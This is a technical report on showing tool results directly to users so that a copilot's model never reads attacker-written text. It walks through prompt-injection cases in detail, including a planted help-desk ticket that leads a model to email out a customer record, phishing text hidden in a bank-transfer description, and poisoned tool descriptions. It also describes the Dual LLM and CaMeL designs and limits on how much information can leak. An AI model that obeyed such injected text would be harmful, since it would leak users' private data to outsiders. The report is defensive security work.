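# Showing Tool Results Directly to Users as a Defence Against Prompt Injection

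## How a copilot uses tools, and how instructions get in through the results

A copilot is an application in which a language model answers a user's requests and calls tools on the user's behalf, for instance to look up an order or search a mailbox. In most copilots, the model reads whatever a tool returns and then reports it to the user. Outsiders often write part of that data, and the model may follow instructions that an attacker has put there, which security researchers call prompt injection. One defence is direct rendering, in which ordinary software shows the tool result to the user as a table, card or chart, and the model never reads the contents.

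### The tool loop

A language model only produces output, mostly text. To look something up or send an email, it writes a request in an agreed format, and a separate program, the host, carries it out. The host is the application that runs the model, passes tool results around and draws the screen. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, presents this arrangement as a contract in which "the model never runs anything on its own". The developer describes each tool and the inputs it accepts. The model decides when to call a tool and fills in the inputs. It receives the tool's description and whatever the host sends back, but never the tool's code.

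The rest of this report uses a help-desk copilot as its example. Its model has tools to list support tickets, read customer records and send email. When a support worker asks the copilot for today's open tickets, the following happens.

1. The host assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for its next output. At this point the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the worker's request.
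2. The model outputs a tool call: the name of the ticket-listing tool, with "open" and today's date as inputs.
3. The host runs the tool against the ticket database and gets 40 tickets back. These 40 tickets are the tool result.
4. The host appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again.
5. The model either calls another tool, which returns the process to step 3, or writes an answer for the user.

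Other products work similarly. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how the Copilot Chat extension for the VS Code editor appends each tool's output to the conversation history and sends it back to the model, which may then call another tool. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting applications to tools, follows the same sequence. The message flow in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) shows the tool's server returning the result to the application, which then passes it to the model. The application therefore has the result before the model does and could do something else with it.

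### Instructions and data in one stream

Step 4 makes a copilot useful, because a model with the tickets in its context can summarise them, compare them and choose what to do next. The step also puts text written by 40 strangers into the same context as the worker's request.

The host labels tool output. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to return it in a separate marked block, although the message containing that block has the role "user". VS Code also separates the standing instructions, the user's request and the tool output in the data it sends. But GitHub says that on the server these messages are all "blended into a single text prompt for inference". The labels are then just more text in the prompt, and the model computes its next output from the whole prompt.

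SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has a fix. A visitor to a website types text that the site pastes into a database command, and the database runs it as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent way to separate the two. Inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being a word or part of one. He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely.

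Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, here means text written by an attacker that enters the model's context and gets the model to do something the user did not ask for. Some authors also use the term for attacks by users on the application they are typing into. Microsoft calls it "indirect" prompt injection when a third party plants the text. This is the kind that matters for tool results, where the user is honest and the attacker reaches the model through the data.

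Developers can mark outside text more clearly by putting delimiters around it or adding a warning to the standing instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such measures as useful engineering that does "not create a hard security boundary". Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for different roles, such as user and tool, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool markers. In four models, the way the text sounded affected the classifier's result more than the markers did. The classifier still gave the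 text a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being the user's, and never more than 20 per cent of being a tool's.

This also affected behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the researchers kept the command fixed and varied the words around it. The attempts that registered least as user text succeeded 2 per cent of the time, and those that registered most succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The four models in the classifier study were of moderate size, well below the largest. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, all but one of the models followed a standard injected command no more than 2 per cent of the time. Models do learn to discount instructions in tool output, but this tendency depends on wording, which the attacker chooses. That is one reason why training and filters have not stopped every injection.

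### Why JSON does not help

Much of what tools return is structured data, meaning data in named fields, such as JSON or the rows of a table. A support ticket might reach the host like this:

```json
{
  "ticket": 4127,
  "status": "open",
  "opened": "09:12",
  "customer": "C-2093",
  "description": "whatever the sender typed into the contact form"
}
```

Some parts of a help-desk ticket are safer than a web page or an email. The software assigns the ticket number, and a field that accepts only numbers cannot contain a sentence. If the software allows only "open", "pending" and "closed" as a status, an attacker cannot write an instruction there either. But the description has to accept any sentence, including one addressed to the copilot, because customers need to explain their problems in it.

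Checking the record against a schema, the formal description of its fields, does not keep instructions out of its text fields. In the weather example in the Model Context Protocol specification, the schema declares temperature and humidity as numbers but weather conditions as a "string", or text. In its example of a user list, the identifier, name and email address are all strings. A host that validates a result against such a schema confirms that these fields contain text but does not check what the text means.

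JSON gives some protection. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends it for outside content because the format escapes quotation marks, so an attacker cannot close the field early and make the rest of the text appear to stand outside it. In the guide's example, the body of an incoming email tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and send out a secret key. After encoding, that sentence is still in the body field, word for word. The guide says the encoding makes it "unambiguous that this is data, not a directive". That is true for a program that parses JSON, which has fixed rules for where a string starts and stops and never acts on what it contains. For a model, the quotation marks and field name are further cues, which it may or may not weigh correctly. Anthropic trains Claude to treat instructions inside tool results with scepticism, and its guide also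 recommends screening and limited permissions.

An attacker can get instructions to a model through a field as small as a bank transfer's description. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security firm, Blue41, tested the assistant of the online bank Bunq. The testers sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant fetched the records, the model read the description, and the assistant presented a phishing message as a request from the bank to log in again. Bunq already had guardrails, but the text was close enough to an ordinary payment description to pass them. Blue41 sells this kind of protection, so it has an interest in the story, though it also says that the bank's later fixes worked. The customer had asked only for a list,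 which a banking app can display without a model.

### An attack through one ticket

Now suppose an outsider with no account on the help-desk system wrote one of the 40 tickets, using the contact form that anyone can fill in. In the description field, the outsider wrote an instruction for the assistant to email a certain customer's record to an outside address.

The worker asks for today's open tickets, and steps 1 to 3 go as before. At step 4 the host puts all 40 tickets into the context, including the planted one. If the model treats the planted sentence as an instruction, it outputs a call to the customer-record tool instead of an answer. The host runs the call and adds the record to the context. The model then calls the email tool to send the record to the outsider's address. Finally, it writes the ticket summary the worker wanted. Sending the record to the outsider is exfiltration, the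 unauthorised transfer of private data to an attacker, and the worker may see no sign of it.

No part of the host has malfunctioned. Each tool call was well formed, and the worker has every right to read customer records and send email. The outsider has neither right, but used both through the model. Security engineers have long called a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges a "confused deputy", and David C suggests thinking of language models as inherently confusable deputies. The host could ask the worker to confirm every outgoing email, and a careful worker would probably catch this one. But Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

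Something very similar happened in commercial products. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw in a Microsoft copilot that let text in a SharePoint form make the system send customer data to an attacker's email address. In Salesforce's Agentforce, instructions typed into a public sales enquiry form could make the agent return customer data by email. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) credits the security firm Capsule Security with finding both flaws, which the two companies have since patched. In September, Poireault's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (2026) reported further weaknesses in Agentforce that exposed customer data through prompt injection.

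Attackers may have aims other than stealing data. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* outlines a scenario in which an agent reads a support ticket during routine sorting, follows instructions hidden in it, and encrypts every customer email in a database. Attackers can also steal data when the copilot has no email tool. In EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Willison (2025) discussed, the data could leave through a link in the copilot's answer.

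### The same request with the table drawn by software

When the worker makes the same request and the model calls the same tool, the host can instead pass the 40 tickets to a renderer, the part of the host that turns a tool result into what the user sees. The renderer draws a table with 40 rows, and the model receives only an acknowledgement, "40 tickets displayed". Existing interfaces allow this. In the message format of Anthropic's tool guide, the application writes the block that reports a tool's result, and the content of that block is optional.

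The planted ticket still appears in one row of the table, where the worker can read it and may question it. The model's context contains only the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the worker's request, the model's own tool call and the acknowledgement, none of which the outsider wrote. Because the planted sentence is not in the context, it cannot prompt the model to fetch a customer's record or email it to anyone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a closely related design, the action-selector pattern, in which the model chooses among predefined actions and gets no feedback from them. They consider such agents immune to prompt injection through the results.

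The worker has the list and has lost nothing so far, but people who look at a list of tickets usually want something done with it. The worker might next ask, "Which is most urgent?" Answering requires reading and comparing the descriptions, and the model has been told only that 40 tickets are on the screen. Or the worker might write, "Close the duplicates." If the copilot also has a tool for closing tickets, the model would have to read the tickets to find the duplicates before calling it. The host could handle either request by passing the 40 descriptions to the model after all, but they would include the planted one.

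## What it means to show a result without the model reading it

In the help-desk example, the worker saw a table of 40 tickets and the model received "40 tickets displayed". Direct rendering generalises this arrangement, and a design must meet three conditions to qualify.

- **Ordinary software draws the result.** The renderer is code that a developer wrote, and it puts the fields of the tool result on the screen as they are. No language model rewrites them on the way.
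- **The model receives only an acknowledgement in a fixed form.** The developer settled its wording before the tool ran, so nothing in the tickets can add a sentence to it.
- **The contents stay out of later contexts too.** The model does not read them at the next turn, the next day or after an error.

A developer can easily break the rule about acknowledgements by adding a detail meant to be helpful. Suppose the host sends the model a message saying that 40 tickets were displayed and giving the name of the newest ticket's sender. The sender typed that name into the contact form, and a name field usually has room for a short instruction.

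Later contexts matter because the host sends the whole conversation to the model again at every turn. If the host saves the table in the chat history so that the worker can scroll back to it, and then builds the next context from that history, the model reads all 40 descriptions one turn late. This is called re-entry. OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden untrusted web tool transcripts* guards against re-entry in an AI agent by removing the details of tool results from the transcript that the model receives later, and from the text that the agent condenses when a conversation grows long. Its stated purpose is to reduce "prompt-injection replay risk". OpenClaw's model reads web content when it first arrives, so the agent does not use direct rendering, but a host that does would need the same precaution.

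All three conditions apply to each tool result separately. A help-desk copilot could show the ticket list directly to users and still let its model read the company's opening hours, which outsiders can't edit.

### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) gives an early description of the idea. Willison thought nobody could yet stop a model from obeying instructions in text it reads, and he asked what kind of assistant developers could responsibly build in the meantime. He proposed dividing the work between two models and a controller, which is ordinary software with no language model in it. The privileged model takes the user's requests and has access to the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes that it may "go rogue at any moment". The controller talks to the user, runs the tools and calls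 both models.

Willison's example is a user who asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model outputs an instruction to fetch the latest email and store it under the name $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it. The privileged model knows the name but not the text.
4. The privileged model outputs an instruction to have the quarantined model summarise $VAR1.
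5. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends it to the quarantined model, which writes a summary.
6. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summarising is complete.
7. The privileged model outputs a reply that introduces the summary and contains the name $VAR2. The controller puts the summary in place of the name and displays the reply.

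The privileged model has written a reply that includes text it has never read. The controller acts as both host and renderer, and its message in step 6 is an acknowledgement. If the user had asked only to see the email, the privileged model could have used direct rendering, telling the controller to display $VAR1 without involving a second model.

Willison's central rule is that free text from the quarantined model must never reach the privileged model, because a planted instruction could survive in that text. He allows one exception, when the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on.

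Variables can also go to places other than the screen. In the version Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, a quarantined model finds an email address in an untrusted text, and the privileged model passes the variable holding that address to the email tool without seeing the address. Whoever wrote the text may therefore have chosen the recipient. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that the planning model alone determines the sequence of actions, but malicious content can still shape the values used in them. CaMeL, a later design from Google DeepMind, addresses a flaw of this sort, as Willison acknowledged in a 2025 update to his post. With direct rendering, the stored result goes only to the screen, so it cannot supply an email's recipient.

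Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" and expected it to make assistants much more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. The complexity worried him most, because a single mistake that let untrusted text through to the privileged model would waste all the work of keeping them apart. He also pointed out that the quarantined model's output could still trick the user. The model might encode the private data it had read as a meaningless-looking string and tell the user to paste it into a website in return for a funny picture.

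Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of the pattern in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The drawbacks it listed include a second model call and an agent that works from summaries instead of the original text. Direct rendering avoids both, since it needs no second model and shows the user the original. Willison's worry about mistakes still applies, because one careless log entry or error message can put the whole result into the model's context.

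### The action-selector pattern

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a simpler design, the action-selector pattern, in which there is only one model and it gets nothing back from its actions. The developer writes a list of permitted actions, and the model only matches the user's request to one or more of them. They compare the model to a switch statement, which in many programming languages chooses a branch of code according to a value.

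One example is a customer-service chatbot with three actions. It can retrieve a link to the customer's last order, refer the customer to the settings panel to change a password, or refer the customer there to change payment details. A customer who asks where their sofa is would receive the order link. Ordinary software looks up the link and shows it to the customer, and the model never receives the order details. The developer can also leave blanks in an action for the model to fill in, such as the date in a database query.

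In a longer case study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to a furniture shop's chatbot. The developers list the requests that an honest customer might make. Software then measures how close an incoming message is to each request, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If one is close enough, the software carries it out and sends the result to the customer. The chatbot wrongly turns away any reasonable request that the developers did not foresee. The main threat comes from the customer's own message, because the shop's staff write the data that the chatbot looks up. A customer might try to make the chatbot say something embarrassing, or might enter a malicious prompt that an attacker has supplied. The list helps in both cases, since even a manipulated match can only lead to an action that the developers considered safe.

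In a 2025 commentary on Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison says that an agent of this kind cannot read an email or a web page, but it can trigger an action such as displaying a message to the user.

An action-selector agent that shows users their data is using direct rendering for every tool it has. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call their file-handling assistant "trivially immune" because its model never looks at any data. A copilot that renders only some results directly can do more. Its model receives an acknowledgement when a step finishes, so it can go on to another, and it can read results from tools whose data no outsider can write. But the developer has to decide correctly, for each tool, which data outsiders can write. If the developer forgets that customers choose their own display names and lets the model read customer records, an attacker can put instructions in a display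 name, however carefully the host handles the tickets.

### Designs that look similar

A model may still read a tool's result even when software displays it to the user as a table. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a web toolkit from the company Vercel pairs each tool with a visual component that a developer has built. When the model calls a weather tool, the server draws the weather component from the tool's output and places it in the chat. The same output may also go back into the conversation for the model to read. If it does, a planted ticket is as dangerous as it would be in a copilot that answers in plain text. The worker would see the same table either way, so the only way to tell is to check the host's code or logs.

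Some copilots show a summary next to its source data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a shopping assistant that lists the pros and cons of products and quotes a customer review for each point. The quotations help a shopper check what the assistant says about the toaster it recommends. But if a planted review got the model to rate a rival toaster poorly, the rival may be missing with no quotation to explain why. The same researchers describe a chatbot for medication leaflets in which the model finds the relevant passages and the user sees only exact copies of them. Someone could still word a question so that the model leaves out the passage on who should not take the drug. A help-desk copilot would have a similar weakness if its model read all 40 tickets and picked five for the table. The five would be genuine, but the planted ticket could have influenced the choice, and the model that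 read it would still have the email tool.

Structured output restricts what a model writes, whereas direct rendering restricts what it reads. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed schemas and lists of permitted values between the steps of an agent, so that attackers have no free text to carry their instructions. OpenAI says that these measures, together with isolation, "greatly reduce, but don't fully remove" the risk. They work best when every field is narrow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could receive outside documentation only as a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison wondered whether even that was safe, and suggested that an attacker might try the name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which fits within the limit and alludes to a command that deletes files. A more basic difficulty is that a tool call is already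 structured output. When the planted ticket made the copilot email a customer's record to an outsider, any schema for the email tool would have accepted the call, because its recipient and body were both valid.

In other products, the model designs the screen. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* describes interfaces that a language model assembles to suit each request while the user waits. Running code that a model has just written is risky, and Google's *Introducing A2UI* presents an open format that avoids this. The model sends a description of the screen, and the application draws it from a catalogue of approved components, such as cards, buttons and text fields. In one of Google's examples, a landscaping customer uploads a photo, and the agent uses a model to interpret it and then composes a form to match. The catalogue protects the application against bad code, but the model has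 still read the customer's photo and would read an attacker's photo in the same way.

Asking the user to approve an action is a later safeguard. By the time the approval box appears, the model has read the planted ticket and proposed the email, and the worker has to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI advises developers who connect outside tools through the Model Context Protocol to have users confirm every operation, including those that only read data. Because frequent requests make people less vigilant, Microsoft's *Information-flow control* proposes consulting the user only when an action breaks a security policy. With direct rendering, the model doesn't read the planted ticket, so the ticket cannot cause it to propose the email. Approvals may still be useful because, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out, models misread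 requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy.

### The acknowledgement includes a row count

"40 tickets displayed" contains a number that depends on the data. *Tools that emit UI artifacts*, part of the documentation for the web framework Warlock.js, shows the same arrangement for a product search. The tool sends product cards to the screen through a separate channel and returns only the total to the model.

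An attacker can change such a total, for example from 40 to 50 by submitting ten more tickets through the contact form. But the slot in the acknowledgement holds only a number, so the attacker cannot insert a sentence. Costa and colleagues rank data types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no value carries less than a choice from a short list, and both carry less than a free string, which can carry any amount. A count generated by the software is well towards the safe end of this ranking, and an acknowledgement that includes one still has a fixed form, so the design qualifies as direct rendering.

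The attacker's influence is small but not always harmless. Suppose the developer's standing instructions tell the copilot to email every manager when more than 100 tickets are open. An outsider could trigger that email by flooding the form, without injecting any instructions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes a related attack called branch steering, in which an attacker manipulates what a system observes so that it follows a harmful branch of an approved plan. A developer worried about this can withhold the ticket count and send the model only the word "displayed", but the copilot would then be unable to tell the worker that the list was empty.

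### The model decides each time whether to look

Microsoft's Agent Framework has an experimental security feature called FIDES, which developers have to turn on. Once they do, the host by default stores untrusted results as variables and gives the main model only a reference. According to Microsoft's documentation, the model can then pass a variable to a quarantined model or call a tool that shows it the contents. That tool is useful because the main model sometimes has to read a result to do what the user asked. Costa and colleagues, whose paper introduced FIDES, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, which the assistant cannot do without reading the list.

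Whether this is direct rendering depends on what the model does with each result. If the host displays the tickets and the model never opens the variable, all three conditions hold. Once the model opens the variable, its contents enter the context and the result no longer qualifies, even if the worker has already seen the table. The planted ticket cannot cause the model to open the variable, because the model has not read the ticket yet, but the worker's next question may well do so. Microsoft's design allows for this by marking the context as untrusted from then on, and the host can refuse sensitive tool calls while the mark is there. This is a different defence, because it limits what the model can do after reading the attacker's text. A developer who wants to promise that the model never reads the tickets has to leave out the tool that opens the variable.

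The same decision can be less visible in code. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes agents that write short programs to call their tools. The results stay where the program runs, and the model sees only what the program logs or returns. The main aim is to save money and time. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model sees five rows of a spreadsheet instead of 10,000, and in another the number of tokens falls from 150,000 to 2,000. Programmers often print a few rows to check that their code works, and a model may do the same. If one of the five rows is the planted ticket, its description enters the model's context, and the attacker needs only that row, even though the model sees far less data overall.

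### The model designs a chart from column names alone

Suppose the worker asks for a chart of today's tickets by hour. According to the tool's description, each ticket has an "opened" field that holds a time. From this the model can write a chart specification, which is a short description of the chart in a standard format. This one describes a bar chart with the hour of opening along the bottom and the number of tickets up the side. Charting software then reads the 40 records and draws the bars.

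This is direct rendering, although a model helped design the picture. The model wrote the specification without seeing any tickets, so no ticket could influence it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar database agent, in which generated code processes the data and no model reads it. In Google's landscaping example, by contrast, the model interprets the photo before it composes the form.

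Whether it is safe to show the model the column names depends on who wrote them. In the help-desk system, the developers did. But if the worker uploads a customer's spreadsheet, the customer wrote the headings, which can contain instructions just as easily as descriptions can. The host could replace such headings with neutral labels, though the model might then be unable to tell which column to plot. When charting software cannot interpret a value, its error message often includes that value, so a host that forwards the message to help the model correct its specification also forwards the attacker's text. The message to the model therefore needs a fixed form whether the chart succeeds or fails.

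### A second model writes the displayed summary

Willison's email example is a borderline case. The privileged model never reads the email, and ordinary software displays the final text. But that text is a summary written by another model that has read the email, rather than the tool result itself. The example therefore fails the first of the three conditions for direct rendering.

Having a quarantined model read the result first makes little difference to how an injection can affect the tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses the Dual LLM pattern in a formal model of agents and assumes the worst about the quarantined model. The planning model never sees untrusted content, so an injection can only corrupt the answer that the quarantined model returns. If that answer goes only to the screen, it cannot supply an address to the email tool, just as a result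 shown directly cannot.

The difference is larger for the person reading the screen. Dongol lets the attacker choose the quarantined model's entire answer, which may depend on everything the query contains, including secrets. With direct rendering, the planted ticket appears as one row among 40, under whatever name the outsider gave, and an odd request in it looks like it came from a stranger. In a summary, the same request can appear as the copilot's own advice, much as Bunq's assistant presented an attacker's phishing message as a request from the bank. The summary can also omit a ticket the attacker wants hidden, and a worker who sees only the summary can't tell that it is missing.

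## Why an unread result cannot steer the model

If the host draws the 40 tickets as a table and sends the model only the word "displayed", the planted ticket cannot make the copilot email a customer's record to an outsider. The argument for this rests on three premises:

1. Text in a tool result can steer the model only by being in its context.
2. Nothing from the result enters any context, either then or later.
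3. The user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

It follows that an attacker cannot use the result to choose the copilot's actions.

The argument doesn't depend on how well the model resists instructions. It would hold even for a model that obeyed every sentence it read, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the ticket. However, it rules out only the ticket's influence. The model may still misread the worker's request and email the wrong person, but that would have been just as likely if the outsider had never written the ticket.

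### The same odds for every result

A language model usually picks its output partly at random, so two runs with the same context can differ. A precise version of the claim therefore has to be about probabilities. Let c stand for the context up to and including the tool call, r for the tool result, and ack(r) for the acknowledgement that the host sends when the result is r. The probability that the model's next action is A is then P(A | c, ack(r)), which means the probability of A given that context and that acknowledgement. If the host sends the same words whatever the result, then for any two results r₁ and r₂

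P(A | c, ack(r₁)) = P(A | c, ack(r₂)).

Suppose the model has a 90 per cent chance of telling the worker that the list is ready and a 10 per cent chance of asking whether to sort it. Those chances are the same whether none, one or all 40 of the tickets are planted.

The equality carries over to later steps. The next context consists of the old one, the model's output and whatever the host adds. If the host adds only more constant acknowledgements, or results that no outsider can influence, nothing in the new context depends on r either. This continues until the user types again, since the user has seen the tickets and may write something different because of them.

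### Non-interference

Computer scientists call this property non-interference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined it for systems in which several users issue commands. One group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's commands do not affect what the second group sees. This means that if one takes any history of commands, deletes the first group's commands and runs the system again, the second group must get the same output as before.

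In the help-desk example, the outsider submits tickets and the model receives acknowledgements. Deleting the outsider's submission shrinks the table from 40 rows to 39. If the model receives only "displayed", it gets the same word with or without the submission, so the outsider does not interfere with it. If the acknowledgement includes the count, "40 tickets displayed" becomes "39 tickets displayed", so the outsider does interfere, though only slightly. Goguen and Meseguer give an equally strict example, in which a file does not exist at the start and one user can create, change and delete it. If that power does not interfere with a second user, the system must keep reporting to the second user that the file does not exist, whatever the first user has done.

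Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference for machines that always respond to the same commands in the same way. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved a probabilistic version for a small programming language in which developers can write agents, and checked the proof by computer. Their theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run code.

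Security researchers often use non-interference to protect secrets, requiring that private data have no effect on what an attacker sees. Direct rendering needs the reverse property, which *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity* (Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld) describes as trusted output being independent of untrusted input.

Most useful agents cannot meet either requirement. Dongol's example is a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's free times. It has to respond to what a stranger wrote, and its answer has to reveal something private. Dongol therefore uses a weaker property, under which an agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that a hypothetical copy, whose model never obeys untrusted text, would not also reveal. Costa and colleagues also consider non-interference too restrictive for agents in general. They settle for a property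 that controls where private data goes but lets an observer infer a little from the order of the tool calls.

Direct rendering can meet the strict standard because the model has so little to do. It can show a worker today's tickets without making any decision based on their contents.

### What a varying acknowledgement lets through

An acknowledgement that includes a row count falls short of non-interference, but a developer can calculate the most information it could leak. If the acknowledgement has k possible forms, the model can end up with at most k different contexts after the call, however many different results the tool might return. Identifying one of k possibilities takes log₂(k) bits, so a result can pass at most log₂(k) bits to the model in one call.

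| What the model receives | Possible values | Upper limit per call |
|---|---|---|
| "displayed" | 1 | 0 bits |
| "ok" or "empty" | 2 | 1 bit |
| "ok", "empty" or "error" | 3 | about 1.6 bits |
| a count from 0 to 999 | 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| a 30-character name made of letters and spaces | about 10⁴³ | about 143 bits |

For comparison, the last row shows a field such as a sender's name, which, unlike a count, can hold a short instruction. An attacker would find it hard to spell out an instruction in counts over many calls. A message of 100 characters takes 700 bits at seven bits per character, or about 70 counts, and the model would have no reason to turn those numbers into letters.

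In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider call this sort of influence "contamination". They define it as the amount of information about a program's untrusted inputs that an observer learns from seeing only its trusted inputs and outputs. In a copilot, the model is the observer and the acknowledgement is the trusted output.

An acknowledgement normally carries less information than the limits in the table. If 98 per cent of calls return "ok", 1 per cent "empty" and 1 per cent "error", each acknowledgement carries about 0.16 bits on average. But an attacker who can cause errors at will can change those frequencies, so a developer should plan for the upper limit.

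The limits add up over several calls. Ten acknowledgements with three forms each allow 59,049 different sequences, or about 16 bits. The actual total can be smaller, because later answers may repeat what earlier ones revealed. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that discloses chosen bits of an untrusted number. If one run discloses the last bit and the next run discloses the last two, the total is two bits rather than three. In the same way, counting an unchanged list of tickets a second time gives the model no new information, but the outsider can add some by submitting more tickets between the two counts.

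Garby and colleagues found that repetition was a weakness in CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that grew out of the Dual LLM pattern. CaMeL checks each run of an agent's program against a security policy. Whether the policy blocked a run could depend on a secret, so the outcome could reveal one bit of it. Leaking one bit once would have been tolerable, but the software around the checker tried again after a block, so an attacker could repeat the trick and recover the whole secret bit by bit. Here the information flowed out to an attacker, whereas a ticket count flows in to the model, but in both cases the total grows with each repetition. A host that limits how often the model may repeat a call also limits that total.

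Parts of the context other than the acknowledgement can also vary with the result. If the host timestamps every message, a huge ticket that takes four seconds to load changes the next timestamp the model reads. Costa and colleagues leave timing out of their formal analysis. A developer who wants strict non-interference also has to keep such timestamps out of the context.

### How one bit can do harm

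The number of bits does not measure the damage. A single bit can matter a great deal if the copilot behaves worse for one value than for the other.

Suppose the model has standing instructions to search the support mailbox whenever the ticket list fails to load, and the host lets it read the search results. An outsider discovers that an odd character in the description field crashes the ticket tool. The outsider submits a ticket containing that character and also emails the support address, asking the assistant to send out a customer's record. The ticket tool's acknowledgement changes from "ok" to "error", so the model searches the mailbox and reads the email. The model never reads the ticket tool's results, and the acknowledgement contains none of the outsider's words, but the error still leads the model to use a tool whose results it does read.

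In other designs the attacker's choice is nearly harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may only answer yes or no when asked whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can trick that model into answering yes, which sends the accounts department a file it should not have, but the attacker could have achieved the same thing by writing a fake invoice.

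Researchers disagree about whether a system should let such small values through automatically. Costa and colleagues allow a policy to accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, even for a consequential action, because the attacker controls only one bit. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer of a particular run cannot tell whether an admitted value was harmless or a real leak. They also point out that Costa and colleagues left this option off in their own tests.

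With direct rendering, the developer can at least consider what the copilot might do after each possible acknowledgement. If the acknowledgement has three forms, there are only three cases to check. In the mailbox example, this check would have revealed the problem before an attacker did. A count from 0 to 999 has too many cases to check individually, but the host could report just "none" or "some". Failures need the most care, because developers often write special instructions for them. It is safer for the host to stop after an error and let the worker decide what to do next.

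### Text that arrives by another route

The premise that text steers a model only through its context applies while the model is running. Garby and colleagues build it into their definitions, in which each response is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the conversation so far. But if the company saves the tickets it has displayed and later trains a model on them, the outsider's sentences can affect the new model without appearing in its context. A developer who wants to rule this out must also keep displayed results out of the training data. An attacker might also exploit an ordinary bug in the renderer or the database and take over the host without involving the model.

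Keeping the result out of every context is the host's job, and re-entry by any route breaks that premise.

The premise that the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy is an assumption that attackers can make false. Costa and colleagues explicitly treat the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions as trusted. Dongol excludes malicious tool descriptions, known as tool poisoning, from his analysis.

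Tool poisoning works because the host puts tool descriptions into the model's context before any tool has run. Suppose the help desk adds a parcel-tracking tool from an outside company. Its description contains instructions for looking up a parcel, along with an instruction to first fetch the customer's record and put it in the "notes" input. The model follows this as part of the tool's documentation, and the record goes to the outside company's server as an ordinary input. The server can then return a genuine delivery date. Showing that date directly to the worker and keeping it from the model doesn't prevent the attack, because the instruction was in the description rather than the result.

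A poisoned description can also affect tools from other suppliers. The same parcel company could write in its tool's description that the email tool works only when a certain address is copied in. The model might then add that address to every email, even if nobody ever tracks a parcel. The names and explanations of a tool's inputs can also contain instructions.

One remedy is for the host's developer to write the tool descriptions, or at least read them. This is easy for a ticket database run by the same company, but harder with the Model Context Protocol, where the server that provides a tool also supplies its description and can announce a changed list of tools while the copilot is running. A careful developer would have the host store the approved text and reject any new version until somebody has read it.

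Attackers can also get text into the user's own message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a user may unknowingly copy malicious text from a website into the chat box, and that most of their designs do not protect against this. One design removes the user's message from the context once it is no longer needed. In their example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the request and then writes the answer. The injection cannot influence the answer, though it was in the context when the model wrote the query.

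Direct rendering may even make this kind of accident more common. A worker who wants help with ticket 4127 soon learns that the copilot cannot read it. The natural next step is to copy the description into the chat and ask what the customer wants. If 4127 is the planted ticket, the outsider's instruction is now in the context as part of the worker's own message, which the model is supposed to follow.

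The worker may also believe false information in the ticket. If the ticket lists a new email address for customer C-2093, the worker may ask the copilot to update the record, and the next password reset then goes to the outsider. The model has done what an honest user asked, and the outsider has misled a person, which was possible before help desks had copilots. Non-interference with the model does not protect against this.

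### How well prompts, training and filters work

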